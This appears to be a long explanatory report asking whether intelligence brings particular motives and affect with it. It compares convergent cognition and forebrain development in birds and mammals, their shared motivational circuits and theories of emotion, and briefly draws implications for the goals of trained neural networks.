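# Whether intelligence brings motivation and affect with it: birds, mammals and trained networks

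## What it would mean for motives to come packaged with intelligence

Crows, parrots and apes are among the most capable problem-solvers of all animals, and their abilities evolved separately. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago (older papers put the split at 280 or 300 million). As far as anyone can tell, it did not make tools or plan for the next morning's meal, though some birds and some mammals now do.

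The same animals also seem to want and feel similar things. They play, poke at unfamiliar objects and keep partners for years. These similarities may have nothing to do with intelligence. The motives could be older than the intelligence, and just as common in dull animals as in clever ones. Or intelligence could bring certain motives with it, or be unable to work without them. The answer matters for predicting the aims of other intelligent things, and people now ask the question about artificial neural networks as well as animals.

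In this report, cognition, or capability, means what an animal or system can work out, remember, plan or learn, regardless of what it wants. Motivation is what determines which things it pursues or avoids, and how hard. Affect is a state with a positive or negative value that biases perception, learning and choice. Experimenters can measure that bias without settling whether the animal feels the state. In evolutionary biology, homology is similarity that two lineages inherited from a common ancestor, and convergence is similarity that evolved separately in each.

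### Similar results from distant relatives

Emery and Clayton (2004), in *The Mentality of Crows*, argued for convergent intelligence in apes and corvids, the family of crows, ravens, jays and magpies. Some of their best evidence came from western scrub jays, which hide food and retrieve it later. Experimenters let the jays hide both perishable food and food that keeps. After a short interval the birds went back for the perishable food, but after a long one they ignored it and searched for the rest, so they must have kept track of what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. In a follow-up, the jays hid peanuts and crickets, which they prefer, and learned only afterwards that crickets rot faster than they had expected. At recovery they went for the peanuts. Habit does not explain this well, because the birds applied new information to an existing memory.

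In another experiment, hand-raised jays hid food either in private or with another jay watching, and later recovered it alone. Jays that had previously stolen from others moved their food to new places, but only if another bird had watched them hide it. Jays with no history of stealing did not move theirs. Emery and Clayton inferred that the thieves were projecting their own experience onto the watcher. That is a generous reading, but the result is impressive even without it. Conditions at recovery were identical in the two cases, so the difference had to come from the bird's memory of whether another jay had been watching.

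*Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) added parrots and compared the birds' results with those of primates, test by test. Most birds and mammals can find an object they have just seen someone hide. The animals that can also follow it when it moves out of sight inside a container tend to be corvids, parrots and apes. The figures for patience are also close. In an exchange task, an animal holding one piece of food gets a better one if it hands the first back after a delay. Crows and ravens wait at most three to six minutes, Goffin's cockatoos up to a minute and a half, and capuchin monkeys about 40 seconds.

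A test of cognition is always partly a test of motivation, so a low score can mean that the animal lacks either the ability or the motivation. In tests of patience, crows and cockatoos give up within about 20 seconds if the reward for waiting is more of the same food rather than a better kind, while chimpanzees and macaques will wait three or four minutes for a larger amount. Presumably a crow has the same self-control in both versions of the task but cares less about getting extra food of the same kind. Experimenters can sometimes separate ability from current motivation. For example, scrub jays store food for the next morning according to what they will want then, even when they currently want something else.

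Birds have not matched primates on every test. Large-billed crows could judge how well they had done on a memory test but not how well they would do, whereas rhesus monkeys can judge both. Several of the more striking bird results also come from very few animals, sometimes a single parrot or crow.

The larger difficulty is specifying what has converged. Seed, Emery and Clayton (2009), in *Intelligence in Corvids and Apes*, pointed out that researchers usually define animal intelligence by exclusion, as flexible behaviour that instinct and simple association cannot explain. Corvids and apes solve social and physical problems with comparable speed and flexibility, but far less is known about whether they do so by comparable means. Güntürkün and Bugnyar likewise warn that similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. We can therefore safely claim only that performance has converged,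 which is enough for asking whether animals that perform similarly also have similar motives.

### How the two forebrains grow

Anatomists in the first half of the twentieth century would have expected none of this, because they located reasoning in the neocortex, the six-layered sheet that covers most of the mammalian forebrain, and birds do not have one. Birds use regions of the pallium for complex cognition. The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain and includes the mammalian cortex, but in birds it consists mainly of large clumps of neurons with no obvious layers.

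Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes how that view lost support and the dispute that replaced it. In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of the dorsal ventricular ridge, a large region of the bird's pallium, and found circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later Luis Puelles compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, so he concluded the opposite. The two camps continued to use their own methods. In three studies published together in *Science* in February 2025, researchers tried to combine them.

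Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied how the shared circuit develops. (Amniotes are the group that contains mammals, birds and reptiles.) In this circuit, one set of neurons receives sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. A second set integrates them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium. The team labelled cells that were dividing at a chosen stage of development and later checked where they ended up.

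The neurons form in a different order in chicks and mice. The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge but after other cortical neurons in the mouse. The last neurons to form in the mouse cortex become integrators, while the last to form at the same level of the chick's ridge do not join the circuit. The neocortex grows from the dorsal part of the embryonic pallium, and the bird's ridge grows from the ventral part, which in mammals mostly produces olfactory cortex and part of the amygdala. A single mouse stem cell can produce every type of excitatory neuron the circuit needs, whereas a chick needs at least two stem cells in different places.

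How strongly this supports convergence depends on whether inherited circuits keep the order in which they are built. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues argue that they do, citing the cerebellum, where the same labelling method had shown one order of construction across several amniote species. Some biologists reject this premise and count two cells as homologous if they have the same genes switched on, wherever they grew. The geckos in the study also complicate the picture, because their dorsal circuit forms in the mouse's order and their ventral circuit in the chick's. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues consider convergence the simpler explanation but concede that their methods cannot rule out homology, a caveat that headlines about intelligence having evolved twice tend to omit.

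In *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, a preprint of the second *Science* paper, Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2024) classified cells by which genes were switched on. They compared about 92,000 cell nuclei from the pallium of adult chickens, and some 142,000 from embryos, with cells from mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory neuron types, which damp the activity of other neurons, have a counterpart in the mouse. So do many of the excitatory neurons in and around the hippocampus, which serves memory and navigation, and a main cell type of the arcopallium, which resembles cells of the mammalian amygdala. In most of the rest of the pallium, the excitatory neurons have diverged between chickens and mice.

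Even with data this good, it can be hard to tell whether birds and mammals inherited a trait from a common ancestor or evolved it separately. The published abstract of *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2025) states only that neurons of the bird's mesopallium and of the deep layers of mammalian cortex have similar gene-expression profiles. The preprint made the stronger claim that these neurons are homologous.

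Zaremba and colleagues' strangest finding is that two regions of the bird brain, the hyperpallium and nidopallium, become more alike as they develop. They grow from different parts of the embryo and still contain mostly different cells shortly before hatching, but in the adult several of their cell types are almost impossible to tell apart. Earlier researchers who had only adult tissue suggested that both regions came from one continuous patch of the embryo. That inference was reasonable, but it was false if Zaremba and colleagues are right. Anyone who compares the motives of adult animals can make the same mistake of inferring a shared origin from similarity.

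In the third study, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (2025), Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and colleagues used deep learning to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that control when and where a gene switches on. The enhancer patterns of inhibitory neurons and of non-neuronal cells were highly similar across amniotes. According to Quanta Magazine, mice, chickens and humans also share some of the DNA that influences how the neocortex or the ridge develops.

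Experts still disagree about whether Karten or Puelles was right. Maria Tosches, who studies brain development at Columbia University, thinks Puelles was, while Güntürkün, who once worked in Karten's laboratory, thinks the results lie closer to Karten's view. Fernando García-Moreno, who led the birthdating work, thinks both were partly right. Most of the disagreement is about which level of brain organization to compare. Birds and mammals have similar wiring and inherited their inhibitory cells from a common ancestor, but their excitatory cells mostly were not inherited this way, and their circuits are assembled differently.

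All three studies used chickens, which are not known for planning or deceit. A sensory circuit that hens share with ravens cannot be what makes ravens clever, so something else must have evolved later. Emery and Clayton note that, relative to body size, a crow's brain is about as large as a chimpanzee's, and that the nidopallium and mesopallium have grown especially large in corvids. According to the 2025 studies, this tissue developed differently from the tissue that expanded in apes.

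### What the common ancestor already had

Seed and colleagues insist that a trait is strictly convergent only if the common ancestor lacked it, and the common ancestor of birds and mammals had some intelligence. It had to find food, avoid predators and coordinate four legs. Its hippocampus probably contained much the same excitatory cells as those of chickens and mice today. Güntürkün and Bugnyar observe that chickens, pigeons and rodents all show some memory for what happened where and when, and that newly hatched chicks have a rough sense of number. They allow that birds and mammals may have inherited a set of cognitive skills and then improved on it separately.

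This objection refutes the slogan but not the main claim. No one has reported reptiles that match the level and breadth of birds' performance, and most birds and mammals do not perform like ravens or chimpanzees. Most likely, the common ancestor could learn, remember and find its way around, and a few lineages on each side evolved much more powerful abilities from that base. Güntürkün and Bugnyar use the term parallel evolution for the general pattern in which two lineages start from a similar ancestral trait and independently develop a further similarity.

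Marco Grillo, a co-author of the birthdating study, compares the forebrain circuits to the wings of birds and bats in Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), an analogy Seed and colleagues had used years before. Bird and bat wings are convergent as wings, since a bird's wing extends all the bones of the forelimb, while a bat's is supported by four lengthened fingers. They are homologous as forelimbs, because both groups inherited the arm. Whether "the same thing" evolved twice therefore depends on how one describes it.

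A single motive may combine parts with different evolutionary histories. Suppose a young raven and a young chimpanzee both spend an hour dismantling an unfamiliar object. The urge to approach novelty might go back to their common ancestor, while the persistence and elaborate testing might have evolved recently and separately in each lineage. Whether their "curiosity" is homologous would then depend on which part is meant, just as bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but not as wings.

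### Four things that "packaged" can mean

The claim that intelligence and motives come as a package can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

On the deflationary reading, *shared inheritance*, the motives predate the intelligence. Crows and apes both have them because their common ancestor did, and many animals that never became clever have them too. If this is right, chickens, mice and perhaps lizards should have recognisably the same motives, produced by the same brain structures and chemistry, and the strength of a motive should not depend much on how intelligent a species is. A trained network has no vertebrate ancestor, so on this reading its capability gives no reason to expect such motives in it. They would have to come from another source, such as human-produced data.

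Another possibility is *joint selection*, in which the same conditions favoured both the intelligence and the motives, though neither produced the other. Seed and colleagues supply most of the premises for this account. A young animal that has to learn its adult behaviour reproduces later than one born with that behaviour, so selection favours intelligence only where the environment is complex and hard to predict. Seed and colleagues find that many of the pressures primatologists have proposed for apes (food scattered in space and time, a broad diet, food that has to be dug or prised out, tool use) also apply to corvids. Rooks eat more than 170 species of plants and animals and get over half their food by digging. An animal that lives like that benefits from being able to work out how a shell opens and from being inclined to try, so selection can favour the ability and the urge together.

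Joint selection predicts that intelligence and a given motive will occur together in species with similar ways of life, but that one will occur without the other where ways of life differ. A clever animal that lives alone, for instance, could do without attachment to companions. A network should acquire a motive of this kind if its training rewarded something similar, so one would look for evidence in its training rather than its capability.

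*Functional dependence* is a claim about mechanism: intelligence, or the learning that produces it, does not work without some motive. An animal that never investigated anything would have little to learn from, however good its brain. In animals, the claim requires more than a correlation. No intelligent species should lack the motive, and an individual that loses it should lose some of its ability to learn or solve problems. Less intelligent species may well have the motive too, because the claim is only that it is necessary for intelligence, not that it is sufficient. Applied to machines, functional dependence predicts that a highly capable network must either contain something that does the same job or rely on people to do it by choosing what the network learns from. It does not predict what else the network will pursue, so a system could need to seek information and still be indifferent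 to everything its makers care about.

The last and strongest reading is *fixed content*: intelligence brings particular motives, such as attachment to others or concern for them, whatever the animal's history and way of life. If so, every lineage that becomes intelligent, including the octopus's, should develop those motives, and they should grow stronger as intelligence increases. Every sufficiently capable network should develop them too, however its developers trained it. This is the only one of the four readings that would let someone infer a machine's motives from its intelligence, and the only one that contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

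More than one of these readings can be true at once. Hunger could be a case of shared inheritance, curiosity a case of functional dependence, and attachment a product of joint selection, so there is probably no single answer for all motives. Treating evidence for one reading as evidence for another leads to predictable mistakes. For example, someone might show that learning needs curiosity, which is functional dependence, and conclude that intelligent beings will be kind, which is fixed content.

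### How much two lineages can prove

If crows and apes share some motive, how strongly does that support the idea that intelligence brings the motive with it? The numbers that follow are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

One hypothesis is that intelligence brings the motive with it, so any intelligent lineage has it with probability 1. Another is that there is no link, and a lineage evolves the motive independently with probability 0.3. If the common ancestor of two intelligent lineages lacked the motive, the probability that both have it is 1 if there is a link and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if there is not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/0.09, meaning that finding the motive in both lineages is about 11 times as probable if there is a link. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely should, after finding the motive in both, put the probability of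 a link at about 92 per cent.

Now suppose that the common ancestor already had the motive and that each lineage had a 0.95 chance of keeping it. Under "no link", the chance that both still have it is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The ratio falls to 1/0.9025, about 1.1 to 1, and the undecided person moves from 50 per cent to about 53. The crow and the ape both have the motive, as before, but this is now very weak evidence of a link, because animals keep most of what they inherit and intelligence isn't needed to explain that.

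We rarely know which case applies. If the probability that the ancestor had the motive is the same under both hypotheses, the two cases combine as follows.

| Probability that the ancestor had the motive | Chance that both lineages have it, with no link | Ratio in favour of a link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 11.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 5.8 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 1.2 to 1 |
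| 1 | 0.90 | 1.1 to 1 |

The evidence for a link weakens fastest when the chance that the motive was inherited first rises above zero. A one-in-ten chance cuts the evidence roughly in half. To get close to the full 11 to 1, a researcher has to be nearly certain that the ancestor lacked the motive, which is hard when the animal left no fossil of its brain, let alone of its behaviour.

Two lineages can evolve problem-solving separately while keeping drives that both inherited from a common ancestor. Evidence that intelligence evolved convergently therefore does not by itself show that motives did too. The whole question depends on whether those drives are homologous.

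The ratio of 11 to 1 is also generous because it comes from multiplying 0.3 by 0.3, which assumes that the two lineages were independent. Birds and mammals have lived on the same land, eaten much of the same food, and competed with and preyed on one another. Joint selection is therefore a rival explanation, since the conditions that gave one lineage the motive may also have made it more likely in the other. If the second chance was 0.6 instead of 0.3, the probability under "no link" is 0.18 and the ratio falls to about 5.6 to 1. The choice of examples also creates a selection effect. People tend to write about curiosity and attachment in crows and apes because both groups show them, and a motive found in only one group would attract less attention even though it would be more informative. Two matching cases fall far short of proving a strict link, but one clear case of an intelligent lineage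 without the motive would refute it, because a strict link gives such a case a probability of zero.

A low ratio is not a refutation either. If the motive is ancient, comparing crows and apes hardly changes the estimate in either direction, and in particular it does not count against functional dependence. If every learning animal needs the motive, and evolution therefore supplied it early and never removed it, the pattern would be exactly that of an old inheritance. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence: animals that lost the motive or never had it, experiments that disable it, or artificial systems that learn without it.

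The practical task, then, is to find out how old a given motive is. Biologists can look for it in less intelligent relatives of both birds and mammals, since a motive that hens, rats and lizards all have is probably older than any crow. They can also trace the circuits and chemistry that produce it and ask whether these were inherited from a common ancestor, though the chicken's hyperpallium and nidopallium show that resemblance in adults can be misleading. Most of the relevant circuits and chemistry lie below the pallium, where the two lineages have diverged far less. Güntürkün and Bugnyar trace the basic circuitry of most of the subpallium, the lower part of the forebrain, to an ancestor that lived about 535 million years ago, and *Molecular biology of serotonergic systems in avian brains* (2023) describes the midbrain and hindbrain as relatively stable across vertebrates, while the forebrain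 changed a great deal.

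## Motivational circuits inherited from a common ancestor

The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the forebrain, monitors the state of the body, controls the release of hormones, and drives hunger, thirst, sleep and reproduction. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, keeps the animal breathing and awake and contains circuits that produce many innate actions. A small group of neurons in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, releases dopamine into the striatum and other parts of the forebrain. The striatum lies below the pallium and helps to select actions.

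Dopamine affects both what an animal learns and what it pursues. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys tracks the reward prediction error, a quantity that computer scientists were already using to train artificial learners:

error = reward received + future reward now expected − total reward expected a moment ago

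Suppose an animal expects 0.5 units of reward from pressing a lever and nothing afterwards. If it gets 1 unit, the error is +0.5, the neurons fire more than usual, and the animal becomes more likely to press again. If it gets nothing, the error is −0.5 and firing drops. If it gets exactly 0.5 units, the error is zero and the neurons barely respond.

Birds have a similar signal. In *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds*, Gadagkar, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) recorded from dopamine neurons in zebra finches while playing a distorting sound over one syllable of the song on some renditions. The neurons that project to the song region of the striatum fired less after a distorted syllable and more after an undistorted one. The finches were not fed for singing well, so they must have been comparing what they heard with a standard of their own. According to an essay in Asterisk,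 a bird practising alone gets sharp corrective feedback, but the same circuits suppress the error signals when it sings to a mate. The common ancestor of birds and mammals almost certainly did not learn songs from a tutor, so here an old teaching signal serves a goal that evolved much later.

### Wanting and liking

In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) gave good reasons to doubt dopamine's reputation as the pleasure chemical. They separated "wanting", the pull to pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. They measured liking in animals by facial reactions. Rats, apes and human babies all lick or protrude the tongue at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. After experimenters destroyed nearly all the dopamine in rats' forebrains, the rats would starve with food in front of them, but their faces still reacted normally to sugar in the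 mouth.

Peciña, Berridge and colleagues (2003) tested the reverse, using mutant mice with unusually high levels of dopamine. The mice ran to a sweet reward faster than normal mice, but their faces showed no extra liking for it. Liking seems to depend more on opioids and related chemicals acting at small "hotspots", including one in the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) and one in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output.

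Wanting also responds to the state of the body in a way that simple reward learning does not explain. Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a lever meant intensely salty water in the mouth, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. The rats went straight to the lever and nibbled it before tasting any salt in this new state. They had never had a good experience with the lever, so their brains must have immediately combined the old memory of it with the new bodily need.

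According to Grimm (2020), reward cues or vivid imagery of the reward trigger wanting in pulses, and cognitive goals have less to do with it. This is how people can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Similarly, a cockatoo that works at a locked box for an hour plainly wants to open it, but its persistence doesn't show that it likes doing so. Liking is harder to judge in birds because a beak is much less expressive than a mouth.

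### The social behaviour network and the reward system

Newman (1999), in *The Medial Extended Amygdala in Male Reproductive Behavior*, observed that largely the same brain regions control sex, aggression and parental care in mammals. She proposed treating them as a single social behaviour network. To be part of the network, a region must be involved in several kinds of social behaviour, have connections to and from the other regions, and contain receptors for sex hormones.

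Seven regions qualify. The preoptic area, anterior hypothalamus and ventromedial hypothalamus are in or next to the hypothalamus, and the periaqueductal gray is in the midbrain. The other three are the lateral septum, the medial amygdala, and the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which is closely tied to the amygdala. James Goodson and others later extended the network to birds, reptiles and bony fish.

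Each of these regions has more than one function. The preoptic area, for example, influences fights between males, male sexual behaviour and maternal care. *Mind the fish*, a review of zebrafish as a model for social neuroscience, argues that complex functions depend less on activity in any one region than on the pattern of activity across a whole network, which can change quickly. Two species can therefore have the same regions but behave differently.

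O'Connell and Hofmann (2011), in *The Vertebrate Mesolimbic Reward System and Social Behavior Network*, joined Newman's network to the reward system. They reasoned that an animal has to assess whether something matters before it can respond sensibly, and that it will keep up social behaviour only if that behaviour is rewarding in some way. Their reward system includes the ventral tegmental area (the midbrain source of much of the forebrain's dopamine), the nucleus accumbens, the rest of the striatum, the ventral pallidum, the hippocampus and the basolateral amygdala. The lateral septum and the bed nucleus belong to both systems. They called the combination the social decision-making network and concluded that both parts were already present in early vertebrates.

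Researchers compared position, connections, chemistry and gene expression to decide which regions are homologous, along with embryonic origin where a region's identity was in dispute. In mammals, birds and reptiles, for example, the lateral septum lies beside the fluid-filled lateral ventricles, receives one-way input from the hippocampus and sends fibres to the hypothalamus. In frogs it has the same inputs and outputs. In bony fish, whose forebrain develops into a very different shape, two regions have similar connections and contain the same hormone receptors. It is unlikely that all of these resemblances are coincidences.

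O'Connell and Hofmann considered function separately from homology, because a homologous region can acquire a new role and unrelated regions can acquire the same role. The functional evidence for the periaqueductal gray is strong. Electrically stimulating it makes frogs call, and damaging it silences them. Damage can also leave humans mute. Female ring doves need the corresponding region to make courtship calls, and in midshipman fish it helps start calls and set their length.

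The bird evidence is good for several other regions too. In songbirds and quail, the hypothalamic regions become active during courtship, mating or territorial intrusions. Damage to the ventromedial hypothalamus stops birds from incubating their eggs, and the region affects feeding in both birds and mammals. Damage to the lateral septum makes both pigeons and rats attack intruders less. But damage to the septal region makes field sparrows, which are territorial, more aggressive, and reduces both aggression and courtship in zebra finches, which live in flocks. Evolution seems to have kept the region and its connections but changed how they affect behaviour.

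Kotrschal (2023), in *Wolf–Dog–Human*, writes that the social behaviour network has stayed essentially the same in structure, chemistry and function for 450 million years, so that people share it with sturgeons and newts. He allows that evolution has adjusted some of the signals and outputs, but the opposite responses of two songbirds to septal damage are hard to reconcile with unchanged function. O'Connell and Hofmann were more careful, writing that the similarities suggest but do not prove a common origin. They found the amygdala especially hard to match across species because it develops partly from the pallium and partly from below it. Their table of functional roles has no entry for birds under either the anterior hypothalamus or the basolateral amygdala.

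Specialists who accept Newman's network also have doubts about the extension. Some of the reward regions still lack a secure counterpart outside mammals, and few experiments have tested whether those regions affect social behaviour. Kabelik (2018) provides some support, reporting that the combined network in reptiles responds to important cues in ways that depend on the social context. *Structural connectivity of the fore- and mid-brain in prairie voles*, published in 2025, still calls the social decision-making network a hypothesis.

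In a second study, published in *Science* in 2012, O'Connell and Hofmann compared the distribution of ten gene products across twelve brain regions in 88 vertebrate species. The distribution of receptors had changed less than that of the molecules that bind to them. So evolution may have produced new social behaviour partly by changing where the brain makes a signal while mostly preserving where it can receive one. In UT Austin's *Vertebrates Share Ancient Neural Circuitry for Complex Social Behaviors, Biologists Find*, Hofmann concluded more broadly that much of the circuitry people use for social behaviour is very old.

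Neuropeptide Y, a chain of 36 amino acids that stimulates eating, is an old signal with several uses. Quintana, Jalabert and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroendocrine Mechanisms Underlying Non-breeding Aggression*, note that the bird and mammal versions differ by a single amino acid. They compared song sparrows with the banded knifefish, an electric fish from Uruguay, because both defend territories outside the breeding season. Song sparrows have more neuropeptide Y in several regions of the social behaviour network outside the breeding season than during it. After half an hour facing a caged rival and recorded song, they also increase production of one of its receptors in the hypothalamus, but only outside the breeding season. In knifefish that win a territorial contest, the gene for neuropeptide Y becomes more active in the preoptic area, while in losers the gene for a peptide that suppresses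 appetite becomes more active instead.

As a hypothesis for future tests, Quintana and colleagues suggest that scarce food raises neuropeptide Y, which in turn promotes fighting over territory. Even if they are right, sparrows and knifefish might have separately evolved the use of this appetite signal in winter fighting. The peptide would then be homologous, but its role in winter fighting would be convergent.

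For the basic drives, though, shared inheritance is by far the most likely explanation. If fish, frogs, lizards, chickens and mice all have recognisable versions of the circuits for feeding, mating, fighting and calling, the common ancestor of crows and apes had them too. Finding those drives in two intelligent lineages is then only weak evidence that intelligence brings them, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1 to 1.

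### Panksepp's seven systems

In *Affective Neuroscience* (1998), Jaak Panksepp went further, arguing that these circuits produce emotions and that mammals inherited at least seven distinct emotional systems. He wrote their names in capitals to show that he meant brain systems rather than the everyday words. His main evidence came from electrically stimulating sites deep in the brain. Stimulating some of these sites makes an animal behave in a coherent emotional way. The animal will also work to turn the current on or off, which suggests that the stimulation does more than trigger reflexes. Rats that lose the cortex soon after birth still play, so the urge to play cannot come from the cortex.

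The table lists the seven systems and the more direct evidence from birds. This evidence comes from experiments on bird brains or chemistry, not from inferences based on a region's resemblance to its mammalian counterpart.

| System | What it drives in mammals | Direct evidence in birds |
|---|---|---|
| SEEKING | Exploration, foraging, pursuit of rewards | Good: dopamine neurons signal song errors in finches, and pigeons will work for stimulation of some brain sites |
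| FEAR | Freezing and flight | Good: damage to the arcopallium makes wild ducks less inclined to flee |
| RAGE | Attack when restrained or thwarted | Partial: septal damage changes aggression, but mostly in territorial disputes |
| LUST | Courtship and mating | Strong: studies of hypothalamic regions and the bed nucleus in several species |
| CARE | Looking after young | Partial: hypothalamic damage stops incubation, and the bed nucleus is active in brooding quail |
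| PANIC/GRIEF | Distress at separation | Strong for the chemistry: opioids quieten isolated chicks |
| PLAY | Rough-and-tumble play | Little beyond the behaviour itself |

In the best-known bird experiments on PANIC/GRIEF, Panksepp and colleagues showed in 1978 that tiny doses of opioid-like peptides reduced the loud cheeping of domestic chicks separated from their companions. Opioids have the same effect on isolated puppies and young guinea pigs. Shared inheritance predicts this similarity even in animals that, like chicks, are not especially clever. For FEAR, Medina, Abellán and Desfilis (2019), in *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality*, point out that the pallial part of the mammalian amygdala and the rear part of the ridge in birds and reptiles both contribute to fear, stress and social behaviour. Both also send signals through similar relays to the hypothalamus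 and brainstem.

The seven systems may not all be equally old. SEEKING is the most general and, as Kotrschal says, supplies drive for almost every kind of behaviour. Almost any animal could use SEEKING and FEAR, but separation distress is useful only to a young animal whose parent or group will respond, and most lizards and snakes leave their young to fend for themselves. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals did too, the two lineages may have evolved separation distress independently, using the same inherited parts (pain circuits, opioids and a midbrain region that controls calling). The chick experiments are compatible with both independent evolution and inheritance from the common ancestor.

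### Are the circuits emotions?

Joseph LeDoux, who did much of the classic work on how rats learn to react to threats, accepts that the circuits are old but objects to calling them emotional. In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain* (2012) he proposed the term "survival circuits" for the systems that handle defence, feeding, fluid balance, temperature and reproduction. He argues that the defence circuit detects a threat and makes the heart race and the body freeze, while fear is a conscious feeling that arises only if the brain can also represent that this is happening to it.

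LeDoux's best evidence comes from people, because they can report what they feel. A threatening picture shown too briefly for someone to see can activate the amygdala and make the skin sweat, although the person reports no fear. People can also feel fear without an amygdala. Feinstein and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and Panic in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Damage*, studied three people who had lost the amygdala on both sides, including SM, a woman famous for fearing almost nothing. All three panicked when they breathed air rich in carbon dioxide. If the amygdala response and fear can each occur without the other in people, then an active amygdala in a rat or its counterpart in a crow does not establish that the animal is afraid.

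Panksepp answered that LeDoux had been looking too high in the brain, and that the feelings come from the midbrain and hypothalamus. This would explain why the patients without an amygdala could still panic. When surgeons stimulate such deep sites in human patients, some report sudden and powerful emotions, including despair and shame. LeDoux's side can reply that these patients also have a cortex, which may turn the activity below it into a feeling. The decisive experiment would be to stimulate these sites in someone without a cortex and ask what they felt, but that person could not answer. *Neuroimaging of human and non-human animal emotion and affect* makes the general case that animals with common neural structures may also share what those structures produce, but it calls comparison between distant groups such as mammals and birds very delicate.

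Lisa Feldman Barrett raises a more radical objection in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) and earlier papers, where she denies that fear or anger corresponds to any one circuit. A frightened rat may freeze, run or attack, depending on the situation, and each of these behaviours has its own circuitry, but people group them under the word "fear". In her view, the brain constructs an emotion by using learned concepts to make sense of sensations from the body, so a creature without the concept of anger does not have anger in the human sense.

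Panksepp replied that Barrett relied too heavily on human brain imaging, which blurs small neighbouring regions together, and gave too little weight to experiments that switch emotional behaviour on. Later work with finer tools partly supports both of them. Lee, Anderson and colleagues (2014) used light to activate one type of cell in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. Weak activation made the mice mount other mice, and strong activation made them attack. These behaviours are innate and can be explained without a concept of anger. But a single group of cells that can produce both mating and attack doesn't fit neatly into Panksepp's scheme, which has separate systems for LUST and RAGE.

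Neither LeDoux's nor Barrett's criticism rules out that birds and mammals inherited motivational circuits from a common ancestor. LeDoux accepts that the circuits control what animals pursue and avoid. Barrett accepts that other animals have what she calls affect, which can be pleasant or unpleasant and calm or agitated. The disagreement about feelings matters a great deal for how people should treat crows and rats, but we can ask how old the motives are without resolving it.

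### Learning and steering

An account of inherited motives also has to explain how fixed circuits can guide an animal through a world its genes could not anticipate. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, proposes that the brain has two interacting parts. As Asterisk describes it, the learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. It produces little of use at birth and builds its model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate. It runs reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that the learning subsystem learns from. The same kind of cortex can therefore learn different things in a human than in a squirrel.

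The steering subsystem needs its own senses because it must respond to things like faces and predators before the cortex has learned what they look like. In mammals the superior colliculus, a visual area in the midbrain, detects some important shapes and movements without such learning. Reactions to abstract things are harder to explain. Someone who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague may feel intense shame, though no innate circuit can contain the concept of a colleague. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls "Thought Assessors", learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If certain learned patterns reliably come before an innate reaction, the assessor links them to it, and later the thought alone can trigger the reaction. The essay in Asterisk is sympathetic to the theory but acknowledges that its details are far from validated.

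*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that credits Byrnes with inspiring the idea, looks for the division in cell counts. Recent atlases of the mouse brain classify neurons by which genes they have switched on. The hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions contain the greatest variety of types. Different parts of the cortex mostly repeat the same set of types, with small variations, as do different parts of the striatum and cerebellum.

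The preprint expresses this as two power laws, in which the number of cell types grows as the number of neurons raised to some exponent. The exponent is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. For illustration, ten times as many neurons would mean about 1.6 times as many cell types with an exponent of 0.2, and about 16 times as many with an exponent of 1.2.

The proposed explanation is that a general learning algorithm can run on many copies of the same circuit, whereas every innate behaviour needs parts of its own. In swallowing, for example, the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with breathing to keep food out of the airway. An animal cannot safely learn this by trial and error, so the specialised circuit has to be innate. The preprint compares the steering subsystem to the reward function of the chess program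 AlphaZero, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the animal's version has to cover a vast range of situations. In rodents, experimenters have linked particular groups of cells to thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and the effects of social isolation.

The preprint divides the brain by what each part computes, not by when it evolved. It therefore rejects the similar-sounding "triune brain", Paul MacLean's popular picture of a reptilian core with an emotional layer and then a rational layer added on top. The ancestor of all vertebrates already had both a pallium and a hypothalamus, and even fruit flies have a learning centre, the mushroom body. The preprint places compassion, social bonding and curiosity in the steering subsystem alongside cruder appetites.

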